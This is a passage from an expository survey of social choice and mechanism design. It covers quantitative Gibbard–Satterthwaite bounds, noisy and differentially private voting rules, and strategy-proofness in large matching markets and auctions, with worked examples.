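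Isaksson and colleagues must still show that there are many such places. They start with a pair of profiles on the border between a and b, which differ in one voter's ranking, and a pair on the border between c and d, which differ in another's. They draw a path from the first pair to the second, changing one ballot at a time. The changes preserve every voter's order of a and b in the first half of the path, and of c and d in the second half. At some point the winners must stop being a and b. If a win for a turns into a win for b although the voter's order of a and b hasn't changed, one of the two profiles is manipulable. Otherwise a third candidate has become a winner, and three regions meet.

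The powers of $n$ and $\varepsilon$ come from counting these paths. Each of the two borders has size at least of order $\varepsilon/n$, so the number of pairs to connect is of order $\varepsilon^2/n^2$. A path has about $2n$ steps, and the same manipulable profile can appear at any of them, which reduces the bound by another factor of $n$. A first version of the argument also has $(k!)^2$ in the denominator. Isaksson and colleagues replace this with a power of $k$ by using a finer map, in which each step swaps two adjacent candidates on one ballot.

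The finer map also shows how to find the lie. When a path crosses directly from the a–b border to the c–d border, the profiles involved differ only in how two voters order a, b, c and d, and these four are next to each other on both ballots. Applying the exact theorem to these candidates gives a lie that reorders only those four. The other cases need even smaller changes.

A ballot ranking $k$ candidates has $k-3$ blocks of four adjacent candidates, and each block can be reordered in 23 ways. With twenty candidates, a voter who knows the other ballots therefore has at most 391 lies to check, instead of all $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ other rankings. She can check them quickly if the winner can be computed quickly. Even if the voter, the block and the new order are all chosen at random, the lie succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon^2/(10^9 n^4 k^{34})$.

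So under any neutral rule that isn't close to a dictatorship, manipulations are computationally easy to find on more than an exponentially small share of profiles. Computational hardness could still be a partial defence, because the theorem allows most manipulable profiles to be hard to exploit. Friedgut and colleagues also point out that perhaps only a few voters can manipulate efficiently.

### Rules that treat candidates differently

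Neutrality, which means treating candidates alike, can conflict with treating voters alike. Suppose two voters disagree about candidates a and b, and the rule elects a. If the voters exchange ballots, a rule that treats voters alike must still elect a, but one that treats candidates alike must elect b. In general, with $n$ voters and $k$ candidates, a rule can do both only if $k$ is not a sum of divisors of $n$ greater than 1. With 100 voters and four candidates it can't, because 4 divides 100. Candidates also sometimes stay on the ballot after becoming ineligible, which makes the rule non-neutral.

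Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition. For any $k \ge 3$, if a rule is ε-far from every strategy-proof rule, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{15}}{10^{39}\, n^{67} k^{166}},$$

and reordering four neighbours is again enough. Without neutrality, the two large borders may share a candidate, such as a–b for voter 1 and a–c for voter 2. If each border fills almost all of many slices of the map, where a slice fixes every voter's order of the two candidates concerned, Mossel and Rácz show that the borders overlap. They use reverse hypercontractivity, the inequality behind Mossel's version of Arrow's theorem. In a profile on both borders, voter 1 can switch the winner between a and b and voter 2 can switch it between a and c, so the exact theorem applies to the two of them. If the borders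 fill the slices only partly, the proof looks for manipulable profiles where a border stops inside a slice.

### What the bounds mean for one election

For ε = 0.1, 100 voters and four candidates, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the fraction of profiles that are manipulable is about $10^{-288}$. There are only about $10^{138}$ profiles, so the bound guarantees less than one manipulable profile, while the exact theorem guarantees at least one. The bound starts to guarantee more than the exact theorem at 226 voters. With 1,000 voters it guarantees about $10^{1025}$ manipulable profiles, but these may still be only one profile in $10^{355}$.

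Both facts follow from the form of the bound. The number of profiles grows exponentially with $n$, while the guaranteed share of manipulable profiles shrinks only like a power of $n$. So no rule can make manipulation exponentially rare while staying a fixed distance from the strategy-proof rules. The bound gives no useful information about any particular election. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise the numbers, and a cruder theorem in the same paper gives a much stronger bound when there are few candidates, about $4.5 \times 10^{-33}$ in this example. That theorem has factorials of $k$ in the denominator and measures distance from a slightly larger class of rules.

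Actual rules are far more manipulable. Under plurality, a single voter matters only if the two leaders are tied or one vote apart, so the share of manipulable profiles is of order $1/\sqrt n$, as Mossel and Rácz note. With four candidates and a large electorate, the margin between two given candidates takes any particular value near zero with probability about $0.56/\sqrt n$. There are six pairs of candidates, two values of the margin allow a manipulation, and a tied pair leads the other two about 30% of the time. Multiplying these gives an estimated share of about $2.1/\sqrt n$, or roughly 20% for 100 voters and 0.2% for a million.

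When such a near-tie occurs, every voter who supports a trailing candidate and prefers the runner-up to the leader can gain by switching to the runner-up. These voters are a fixed share of the electorate, so the average number of voters who could gain grows like $\sqrt n$. Mossel and Rácz ask whether any rule that treats voters alike, other than the strategy-proof ones, can do better.

Plurality also shows that any general bound must decline as $n$ grows. But the gap between $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n^{67}$ is huge, and nobody knows where in it the best possible bound lies. It is also unclear whether the bound has to fall as candidates are added. Isaksson and colleagues suspect that for neutral rules it may even rise.

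### Dropping the assumption about votes

Friedgut and colleagues observe that no such theorem can hold for every distribution of votes, since one could choose a distribution that gives manipulable profiles zero probability. Predictable votes are also a problem, as they are for Arrow's theorem. If one candidate is clearly the most popular, near-ties under plurality are exponentially unlikely in a large electorate, but only because the rule almost always elects that candidate. Mossel and Rácz leave a version for non-uniform votes as an open problem.

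In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by measuring a lie's value in extra votes rather than how often lying helps. They count how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need, in the worst case, to be sure of a result at least as good as the one from her best lie.

Under plurality, this number is about half the electorate. Suppose the other voters divide evenly between a and b, and her favourite is c. She can decide between a and b by lying, but honest copies only add votes for c, who starts with almost none. Under the Borda count, $k-2$ copies are always enough, however many people vote. A ballot can put one candidate at most $k-1$ points ahead of another. Her honest ballot already puts the candidate she prefers at least 1 point ahead, so a lie adds at most $k-2$ points to that lead, while each honest copy adds at least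 1.

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this if it treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some election. For any such rule, a limit on the number of copies that holds for all sizes of electorate must be at least $k-2$. Under the Borda count, a lie is therefore never worth more than one extra honest vote when there are three candidates, but it can be worth 18 when there are twenty.

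## Voting rules with noise: leaving only a small gain from lying

The bounds in the previous section count profiles where a voter can gain anything by lying. Another way to weaken strategy-proofness is to limit how much she can gain. This requires rules that use chance, so that one ballot changes the candidates' probabilities of winning rather than the winner outright.

Suppose each voter assigns every candidate a utility between 0 and 1, consistent with her ranking. A randomized voting rule is strategy-proof if no misreport raises a voter's expected utility, whatever her utilities are. It is ε-strategy-proof if no misreport raises it by more than ε. A gain of 1 would mean going from certainty of her last choice to certainty of her first.

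### Randomisation without any gain from lying

In 1977 Gibbard showed that randomisation achieves little by itself. Every strategy-proof random rule is a lottery over strategy-proof rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or allow only two candidates to win. One example is the random ballot, which elects the first choice of a voter drawn at random. Another draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them.

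Such lotteries can be fair to voters and candidates, but Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, found that they approximate familiar voting rules badly. He compared the winner's average score under a strategy-proof lottery with the highest candidate score. For plurality, the score is the number of first places. With four candidates, the worst case for the random ballot is a leader with half the first places and three others with a sixth each. The winner then has, on average, a third of the first places, or two thirds of the leader's score.

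The ratio gets worse as the number of candidates grows, and no other strategy-proof lottery does much better. Suppose there are 100 voters and 100 candidates. Under any such lottery, there are ten candidates whose combined chance of appearing in the pair is at most 20% when a two-candidate rule is drawn. There are also ten voters whose combined chance of deciding the outcome is at most 10% when a one-voter rule is drawn. Suppose the other 90 voters each put a different one of the other 90 candidates first. Then one of the original ten candidates, x, wins with probability at most 10% when one of those 90 voters decides the outcome. If the remaining ten voters all put x first, x has ten first places and every other candidate has at most one, but x wins with probability at most 20%. The winner's average score is therefore at most 2.8, while x scores 10. For $m$ candidates, the same argument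 limits the ratio to about $3/\sqrt m$.

For the Borda count, ignoring the ballots and drawing a candidate at random already guarantees half the best score. Procaccia proved that no strategy-proof lottery can beat one half by a fixed amount as the number of candidates grows. He doubted that his results got around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Gibbard's limit also holds approximately when voters know somewhat less about the other ballots. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) requires honesty to be best only for a voter who believes that the other ballots are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose there are three or more candidates, and a rule meets this requirement, treats voters alike and satisfies a weak form of near-unanimity with tolerance ε. The rule must still be within a constant multiple of ε of the random ballot.

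### Allowing a gain of ε

Randomness is still necessary when we allow a small gain from lying. If a voter can manipulate a deterministic rule, she may value the new winner as much as her favourite and the original winner as little as her last choice, and then lying gains her 1. For any ε below 1, the exact theorem therefore still rules out every deterministic rule that has at least three possible winners and isn't a dictatorship.

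Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, combined randomness with a small permitted gain from lying. They start from any deterministic rule and build a noisy version of it. A candidate's distance from winning is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for the original rule to elect that candidate. The noisy version is δ-close if it never elects a candidate at a distance greater than δ. Electing a candidate close to winning is meant to be acceptable because real elections miscount and lose some ballots anyway.

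With $k$ candidates, the noisy version gives a candidate at distance $d$ the weight

$$\max(1 - \xi d,\ 0), \qquad \xi = \frac{\varepsilon}{k(k+1+\varepsilon)},$$

and elects each candidate with probability proportional to weight. One ballot changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes each weight by at most $\xi$. The weights add up to at least 1, because the original winner has distance 0. It follows that one ballot changes each candidate's probability by at most

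$$\frac{\xi + k\xi}{1 - k\xi} = \frac{\varepsilon}{k}.$$

Over all $k$ candidates the changes add up to at most ε, so no lie can gain more than ε. Candidates at distance $1/\xi$ or more have no chance of winning, which makes the rule δ-close for

$$\delta = \frac{k(k+1+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

Birrell and Pass give an example with 100 million voters, three candidates and ε = 0.001. The formula gives a distance of 12,002 ballots, and they state 12,500. They add that the noisy rule always elects a candidate who wins by that many votes, but this is true only if "wins by" means the number of ballots that would have to change. Under plurality, moving a ballot from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes. If the leader is 12,500 votes ahead and the third candidate is far behind, the runner-up still wins about 32% of the time. The leader is certain to win only with a lead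 of about 24,000 votes, or 0.024% of the electorate.

Whether a gain of 0.001 is small enough depends on the stakes. Birrell and Pass argue that people often don't bother to lie for a tiny benefit, because lying feels bad and finding a useful lie takes effort. But a voter who would pay \$10,000 to get her first choice instead of her last could still gain up to \$10 by lying. Setting ε to 0.00001 would reduce this to ten cents, but the distance δ, which is roughly $k(k+1)/\varepsilon$, would rise to 1.2 million ballots.

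### The threshold at 1/n

The distance δ doesn't depend on the number of voters, $n$, so in a large electorate it is a tiny share of the ballots unless ε is about as small as $1/n$. Any rule therefore has a close ε-strategy-proof version if ε shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ as the electorate grows.

Birrell and Pass also claim that if $\varepsilon < 1/(nk^3)$, the only ε-strategy-proof rules are lotteries over one-voter and two-candidate rules. This is false as stated. One counterexample is the rule that uses plurality with probability ε and the random ballot otherwise. A general bound on mixtures in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) implies that no voter can gain more than ε by lying under this rule.

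However small ε is, the rule isn't one of those lotteries. If every voter puts the same candidate first, the rule always elects that candidate. With three or more candidates, a two-candidate rule can't do that, so the lottery would have to consist of rules that each elect one voter's first choice. A voter who moved a candidate into first place would then always add the same amount to that candidate's chance of winning. Under the mixture with plurality, that amount depends on how everyone else votes. The proof is wrong because it covers only voters whose utilities are evenly spaced, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for all utilities.

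The threshold does hold for the more useful question of how small ε can be if the noisy rule must stay close to plurality. Suppose the rule never elects a candidate at a distance of 4% of the ballots or more. Let 60% of voters rank the candidates a, c, b, and the other 40% put b first. The rule can't elect b, who is at a distance of 10%. Now let half of the first group switch, one at a time, to c, a, b. Candidates a and c then have 30% each and are both at a distance of 5%, so the rule must elect b.

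The chance of b winning has risen from 0 to 1 in $0.3n$ steps. A voter who truly ranks the candidates c, a, b and is happy with anyone except b could reverse her step by reporting a, c, b. Therefore no step can raise b's chance by more than ε, so ε is at least about $3.3/n$. The construction by Birrell and Pass meets the same 4% standard once ε is about $300/n$, so the threshold for three candidates lies between these two values.

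Mennle and Seuken computed the best possible trade-off exactly for small electorates. They define a rule's shortfall as the leader's share of first places minus the average share of the candidate elected, in the worst case. With three voters and three candidates, the random ballot has no gain from lying and a shortfall of 1/9. Plurality with random tie-breaking has a maximum gain of 1/3 and no shortfall, and the best rules in between include mixtures of these two. In general, the shortfall shrinks fastest as ε first rises above zero.

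Their calculations for up to 18 voters led them to conjecture that both the gain and the shortfall can be close to zero in large electorates. The construction by Birrell and Pass implies this for plurality. A candidate at distance δ trails the leader by at most 2δ votes, so setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$ makes both quantities shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

### Why the noisy rule can't usually be exactly right

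A more natural aim might be for the noisy rule to elect the original rule's winner with high probability on every profile. Birrell and Pass show that this is impossible unless the original rule is a dictatorship. For three candidates and ε = 0.05, they rule out electing that winner at least 70% of the time on every profile.

A direct argument from the exact theorem gives a stronger bound. If the original rule isn't a dictatorship, it has a profile where some voter can lie to change the winner from $a$ to $b$, whom she prefers to $a$. Suppose the noisy rule picks the original rule's winner with probability at least $p$ on every profile, and that she assigns utility 1 to $b$ and everyone she ranks above $b$, and 0 to everyone else. Her expected utility is at most $1 - p$ if she is honest and at least $p$ if she lies, so she gains at least $2p - 1$ by lying. If no voter can gain more than $\varepsilon$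 by lying, $p$ is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, or 52.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

The problem arises at profiles where a single ballot decides the winner. A rule that is nearly always right on both sides of such a boundary has to change abruptly there. Under the distance measure, either candidate is acceptable when the result is close, so the rule doesn't have to change abruptly.

### Differential privacy

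A similar construction came from work on protecting personal data. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A random voting rule is ε-differentially private if changing one ballot multiplies each candidate's chance of winning by at most $e^\varepsilon$. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that this limit also leaves people with little reason to lie.

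To bound the gain, let $p_j$ be candidate $j$'s chance of winning if a voter is honest, $p'_j$ the chance if she lies, and $u_j$ her utility for that candidate. Since $p'_j \le e^\varepsilon p_j$,

$$\sum_j p'_j u_j - \sum_j p_j u_j \le (e^\varepsilon - 1)\sum_j p_j u_j \le e^\varepsilon - 1.$$

This bound is only slightly more than ε when ε is small, and it holds for any utilities between 0 and 1. It also extends to groups, since $t$ voters together can change each probability by a factor of at most $e^{t\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.05, however, the bound exceeds 1 and becomes useless once the group has 14 voters.

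McSherry and Talwar also gave the exponential mechanism, a general way to build private rules. For plurality, it elects each candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\varepsilon v/2)$, where $v$ is the candidate's number of votes. One ballot changes each $v$ by at most 1, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, possibly in the opposite direction, so each candidate's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$.

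Suppose candidates a, b and c have 5,000, 4,800 and 200 votes, and ε is 0.05. The weight of b is $e^{-5}$ times that of a, so b wins about 0.7% of the time, and c wins with probability below $10^{-52}$. Under the random ballot, b would win 48% of the time and c 2%. The general bound on the gain from lying is 0.051, but the actual gains are smaller. Even if a and b were tied, a supporter of c who switched to b would raise b's chance of winning only from 50% to 50.6%.

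Exponential weights, unlike linear ones, leave every candidate some chance of winning, but make moderate errors less likely. Birrell and Pass give bounds for both. With three candidates and a permitted gain of 0.005, the linear rule never elects anyone at a distance of more than 2,402 ballots. Its chance of electing someone at a distance of more than 1,000 can be as high as 54%, compared with at most 14% for the exponential rule.

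Privacy also conflicts with other requirements. The Condorcet criterion requires that a candidate who beats every other head to head always win, which a private rule can't guarantee. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) replaces this with a weaker condition, that such a candidate be at least α times as likely to win as any other. Suppose that one ballot decides whether a or b beats all the others. Changing that ballot must then move the odds of a against b from at least α:1 to at most 1:α, a factor of at least $α^2$. Privacy limits the change to a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$, so α is at most $e^\varepsilon$. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) shows that a private rule can reach this limit. At ε = 0.05, the limit is a ratio of about 51 to 49.

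### Lying is nearly optimal too

*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) raises the serious objection that the guarantee gives a voter no particular reason to be honest. If no report makes much difference to her, then every report, honest or not, is nearly optimal for her.

Small gains can also add up to a large change in the result. In the example with 5,000, 4,800 and 200 votes, a supporter of c who prefers b to a can raise b's chance by 0.017 percentage points by switching to b. If all 200 supporters of c do this, a and b tie, and b's chance rises from 0.7% to 50%.

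Lying can even be the best choice whatever other people do. Nissim and colleagues describe a seller who uses the exponential mechanism to choose between two prices, say \$0.50 and \$1, based on what buyers claim the product is worth to them. Suppose each buyer values it at either \$0.75 or \$1.25. Claiming the lower value makes the lower price more likely, so every buyer should claim it. If all of them really value the product at \$1.25, the seller will probably charge \$0.50 and earn half as much as she could have.

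Their repair penalizes lying. With a small probability $q$, the seller ignores the reports, picks one of the two prices at random and holds buyers to what they said. A buyer who reported \$1.25 must buy at \$1, and one who reported \$0.75 may not. A buyer who understates her value then loses \$0.25 whenever the price is \$1, or \$0.125 on average. Lying gains her at most 2ε under the exponential mechanism, so honesty is strictly best if $0.125q$ is at least 2ε. For ε = 0.001, a $q$ of 1.6% is enough. As the number of participants $n$ grows, both ε and $q$ can shrink, and the average loss compared with the best outcome is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$.

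The resulting mechanism is exactly strategy-proof but only approximately optimal. This repair works because buyers still have a decision to make after the seller sets the price, and the seller can restrict that decision. It doesn't carry over to elections, because voters have no decision left to make once the election is over. No other repair can make a plain election exactly strategy-proof while keeping it close to plurality, because the argument for the threshold also holds when ε is zero.

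### Small gains and frequent manipulation

These positive results do not contradict the earlier bounds on how often voters can manipulate, because those bounds apply to deterministic rules and ignore the size of the gain. Noise can make manipulable profiles more common while making each gain smaller.

When a, b and c have 5,000, 4,800 and 200 votes, no single voter can change the result under ordinary plurality. The same profile is manipulable under the exponential mechanism, because a supporter of c who prefers b to a can gain slightly by switching to b. When a and b are tied, one such voter can decide the election under ordinary plurality, and her gain can be close to 1 if the tie would otherwise go to a. The exponential mechanism limits her gain to about 0.006.

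Even without noise, a voter who doesn't know how others will vote may expect to gain little from lying, because ties are rare. Strategy-proofness in the large, a standard for markets with many participants, relies on this kind of uncertainty. The noisy rules limit the gain even for a voter who has seen every other ballot.

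## Markets with many participants: when one report barely moves the outcome

In a large market, a single participant usually has little effect on prices and doesn't know exactly what everyone else will report. Economists have used these two facts to weaken strategy-proofness without adding noise to the rules.

### The exact limits

A matching rule assigns students to colleges, or doctors to hospitals, based on both sides' rankings. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched, and no student and college prefer each other to what they have. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no strategy-proof rule always produces a stable matching.

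Two students and two colleges with one place each are enough to show this. Student 1 prefers college A and student 2 prefers college B, but A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1. One stable matching gives both students their first choice, and the other gives both colleges theirs. If the rule picks the students' favourite, A can claim that only student 2 is acceptable, which leaves the matching A wants as the only stable one. If the rule picks the colleges' favourite, student 1 can get A by listing only A.

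*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) lists similar results for other markets. When students each need several courses, the only strategy-proof and efficient rules are dictatorships, in which students choose whole schedules in turn, which is unfair to those who choose last. When an auction sells several different items, the only strategy-proof and efficient design is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which has serious practical drawbacks.

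### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish propose a weaker standard, called strategy-proofness in the large. It considers a participant who faces reports drawn independently from a probability distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. Utilities again run from 0 to 1. A rule meets the standard if, for every such distribution and every ε above zero, no misreport raises the participant's expected utility by more than ε once the market is large enough.

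Strategy-proofness in the large weakens strategy-proofness in two ways. Honesty has to be nearly optimal only in large markets, and only on average over random reports rather than against every possible set of reports. The condition is still stronger than approximate Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility, a common standard in economics, which requires honesty to be nearly optimal only against the true distribution and assumes everyone knows that distribution. Under strategy-proofness in the large, a participant can be wrong about the distribution and still have almost nothing to gain by lying.

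### Two ways to sell bonds

Suppose a government sells 10 identical bonds. Bids are in whole dollars, and the clearing price is the highest price at which bidders want at least 10 bonds. Alice wants two bonds and values them at \$10 each. Other bidders want six bonds at \$9, four at \$7 and four at \$5. Bidders want only eight bonds at \$8 but 12 at \$7, so the clearing price is \$7. Those who bid more than \$7 get all the bonds they asked for, and those who bid exactly \$7 share the remaining two.

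In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays \$7. Alice gains \$3 on each bond, or \$6 in total. She can't lower the price, because the other bidders alone want 10 bonds at \$7. Bidding \$8 would change nothing, and bidding \$6 would get her no bonds.

In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they bid. Suppose Alice wants two bonds that are worth \$10 each to her. If she bids honestly, she pays their full value and gains nothing. If she bids \$8 for each, she still gets both and gains \$4. Adding more bidders doesn't remove this incentive, because anyone who can predict the clearing price should bid just above it. Milton Friedman argued for uniform-price auctions of government debt partly on these grounds.

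But the uniform-price auction is not exactly strategy-proof. In an example from Azevedo and Budish, 1,000 bidders compete for 2,000 bonds. Everyone, including Alice, wants two bonds and values them at \$100 each, so demand equals supply. If Alice is honest, the price is \$100 and she gains nothing. If she asks for only one bond, total demand is 1,999, the price falls to zero, and she gets a \$100 bond for free. The same lie works with a million bidders and two million bonds. The auction therefore fails even the weaker requirement that honesty be nearly optimal in large markets against every possible set of reports.

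Now suppose that each of the other 999 bidders is equally likely to want one, two or three bonds at \$100. Asking for one bond lowers the price only if the others want exactly 1,998 in total, which has a probability of about 1.5%. About 49% of the time the others want fewer than that, so the price is zero anyway and Alice has given up a free bond. With a million bidders, the chance of lowering the price falls to about 0.05%.

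The uncertainty has to be about something that affects the price. If Alice is sure that all the others want two bonds and is unsure only whether each will bid \$100 or \$200, she can still almost certainly bring the price down to zero. The definition excludes this case by requiring every report to be possible. Azevedo and Budish argue that few real bidders have such detailed information.

### Why a lack of envy is enough

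A participant's report in a market slightly changes the overall mix of reports, which determines prices, and it also determines what she receives at those prices. Azevedo and Budish use these two effects to prove that every rule that treats participants alike and never leads one to envy another's outcome is strategy-proof in the large.

Suppose a participant copies someone else's report. If the overall mix of reports stayed the same, she would get that person's outcome, which she doesn't prefer to her own, so she can gain only by changing the mix. When the other reports are random, her expected gain from changing it shrinks at essentially the rate $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of participants.

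In the uniform-price auction, honest bidders envy nobody because everyone faces the same price. An honest Alice in the pay-as-bid auction would envy those who paid \$9 for the same bonds. The theorem also covers rules that break ties by lottery, as long as nobody envies a person with a worse lottery number, but the proven rate is then slower, essentially $1/n^{1/4}$.

### The classification and the field evidence

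Azevedo and Budish sort well-known rules by whether an incentive to lie survives in large markets. Their classification includes the following:

| Problem | Manipulable even in large markets | Strategy-proof in the large |
|---|---|---|
| Selling identical units | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Assigning one item each, such as a school place | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial |
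| Assigning several items each, such as courses | Bidding-points auction, Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes |
| Two-sided matching | Priority match | Deferred acceptance |

The Boston mechanism fills school places with students who put the school first, and considers lower choices only if places remain. Suppose 400 students put school X first, and it admits 100 of them by lottery. School Y also has 100 places, and 100 students put it first. A student values X at 1, Y at 0.8 and every other school at 0. If she puts X first, she has about a one in four chance of getting in, and if she doesn't get in, Y will already be full. If she lies and puts Y first, she is almost certain to get a place. The lie would still help her if there were ten times as many students and places, and she needs to know only how popular the schools are to see that it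 would.

Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that families in Boston responded to this incentive unequally. Some parents strategically ranked a less popular school high. Others wasted their top choices on schools they had little chance of getting, and in extreme cases their children got none of the schools they listed. At Harvard Business School, researchers had data on students' submitted and true preferences in the course draft. The students misreported, often badly, and were worse off than if everyone had been honest.

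Studies of bond auctions similarly found that bidders shaded their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions but negligibly in uniform-price ones, even with as few as 13 bidders.

Under deferred acceptance, students also apply to schools in order of preference, but schools admit them only provisionally. A school can drop a student if an applicant it prefers applies later, so a student loses nothing by trying for a popular school first. Honesty is therefore exactly optimal for students. Schools can still gain by lying, as college A does in the two-college example, but the rule is strategy-proof in the large for them. Roth's surveys of labour markets found that deferred acceptance performed well and priority matching badly.

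In 2013 the Wharton School adopted a course-allocation system that Budish had designed. The system gives students budgets of artificial money, finds prices that roughly balance supply and demand, and buys each student the best schedule she can afford. In its training materials, Wharton told students that they could not influence the prices, since each was only one of 1,600. In an earlier version of their paper, Azevedo and Budish (2016) report that the new system's better incentives played a key role in Wharton's decision. They also cite student surveys as evidence of its success in the first two years. Administrators had worried about how easily students could manipulate the old system, but they weren't concerned that the new one was not exactly strategy-proof.

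This evidence fits the classification, but it doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. Deferred acceptance also produces stable matchings when people are honest, and Roth attributes its success to that stability. The favourable account of Wharton's system comes partly from its designer. A survey of American medical graduates found that people misreport even under exactly strategy-proof rules, so a good incentive doesn't guarantee honest reports. The evidence that some rules lead to harmful manipulation is stronger than the evidence that being strategy-proof in the large is sufficient.

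### What the weaker standard costs

Defenders of the Boston mechanism point out that students can do better under it than under deferred acceptance if they all misreport optimally. Azevedo and Budish show that a large market can achieve nearly the same results with honest reports. Students tell a central system how much they value each school. The system works out the distribution of preferences, calculates each student's best strategy given that distribution, and plays the Boston mechanism on everyone's behalf. If some students lie, the system adjusts everyone else's strategy to the reports it receives, so honesty remains nearly optimal.

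The same construction works for any rule whose equilibrium outcomes change continuously with participants' beliefs and reports. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that families may find such a system hard to understand, and that stating exactly how much one values each school is harder than ranking the schools. If the welfare gain is small, they think deferred acceptance is probably the better choice.

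### How many colleges can gain

The theory assumes a fixed number of possible preferences. This fits matching markets poorly, because each new college gives students another option to rank. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, let the number of colleges grow and assume each college knows everyone's preferences before it decides whether to lie. Their main theorem shows that the share of colleges that can gain anything by lying becomes small as the market grows.

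In one model of deferred acceptance, students apply to colleges from short lists drawn at random, with some colleges more popular than others. The length of the lists and the number of places at each college stay bounded as the market grows, and every college finds every student acceptable. Then the expected share of colleges that can gain by lying, if everyone else is honest, goes to zero.

To gain by misreporting its preferences, a college must reject a student it would otherwise have admitted. She then applies to another college and may displace someone there, who applies to a third, and so on. The first college gains only if this chain brings it a student it prefers. Because students' lists are short, a large market has many colleges with empty places, and the chain usually ends at one of them.

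A few very popular colleges can be exceptions. Suppose that each of two colleges has a one in three chance of being a student's first choice, however many other colleges there are, and that each college ranks the other's favourite student second. The two students then have the preferences in the earlier two-college example with probability 1/36, so those colleges never lose the opportunity to lie. Kojima and Pathak show that honesty by all colleges is an approximate equilibrium if popularity isn't too concentrated.

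These conditions roughly match the American market for new doctors, where more than 20,000 applicants a year listed about 15 programmes each, out of 3,000 to 4,000. Roth and Elliott Peranson estimated that less than 1% of programmes could have gained by lying, assuming the submitted lists were honest. The theorem fails if students list every college. But if the length of lists is capped, students may have to leave out schools they like. New York City's high-school match allowed 12 choices, and about a quarter of students used all of them.

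### Why elections are different

If we apply both weakenings to elections, every voting rule that treats voters alike is strategy-proof in the large. Everyone gets the same winner, so nobody can envy anyone else's outcome. This result is trivial because a voter's report affects her only by changing the winner, and in a large election that effect vanishes whether or not her ballot is honest.

Suppose a voter prefers c to a and a to b, and thinks that each of n = 1,000 other voters is equally likely to vote for a or b. Under plurality with random tie-breaking, an honest vote for c achieves nothing, while a vote for a raises a's chance of winning by about 1.3 percentage points. This gain shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but lying is better than honesty for every n. In the bond auction, by contrast, an honest bid earns Alice \$6 more than a bid that is too low, even if she has no influence on the price.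 Azevedo and Budish therefore suggest a stricter standard, under which honesty must also be clearly better than some other report in the limit. All the rules in the right-hand column of the table meet this standard, but no voting rule can.

Keeping the random beliefs but allowing no gain from lying is more informative. Andrew McLennan considered rules for three or more candidates that treat voters alike and never elect a candidate when everyone prefers the same other candidate. He proved that such a rule must be the random ballot if honesty is optimal for every voter who believes the other ballots are independent draws from one distribution, whatever that distribution is.

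Random beliefs help so little because honesty must be optimal for all of them. Suppose two voters' rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring candidates, x and y. Neither voter may gain by submitting the other's ballot, so swapping x and y can't change any third candidate's expected chance of winning, whatever distribution the voters believe in. The expected change is a polynomial in the probabilities of the different rankings, with one coefficient for each possible count of the other ballots. Since the polynomial is zero for every distribution, every coefficient must be zero. So the swap can't change the third candidate's chance on any profile.

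*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2015) gives the approximate version of this result, replacing McLennan's other condition with a weak form of near-unanimity. It requires only that, for each candidate, there is at least one profile in which everyone ranks that candidate first and the candidate wins with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Adding error terms to McLennan's proof would give a bound that grows like $n\varepsilon$, which is useless once $\varepsilon$ is about $1/n$. The paper's bound doesn't grow with the number of voters, so the limit is robust.

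The impossibility does not hold for some narrower sets of beliefs. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* assumes that voters think in round numbers, such as whole percentages. With a million voters, a voter then expects any two candidates' totals to be either equal or at least 10,000 votes apart. A rule can eliminate every candidate who is more than, say, 5,000 votes behind the leader, recount the ballots among the remaining candidates, and repeat. In the example with a, b and c, the rule would almost certainly eliminate c and then count the honest voter's ballot for a, so her expected gain from lying becomes exponentially small as the electorate grows. If utilities are also coarse, adding a tiny chance of using a different rule that strictly rewards honesty makes honesty exactly optimal.

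Voters may also believe that other people's votes are correlated with each other or with their own. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, show that ordinary plurality is strategy-proof for a large class of such beliefs. For instance, a voter who expects others to share her tastes will think her favourite is a strong candidate, so she has less reason to vote for someone more popular instead.

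## Measuring how incoherent a set of beliefs is

The beliefs of the voters and bidders in the last two sections follow the rules of probability, but real people often break those rules. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, someone judges "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) cites many experiments that found such errors, some slight and some severe.

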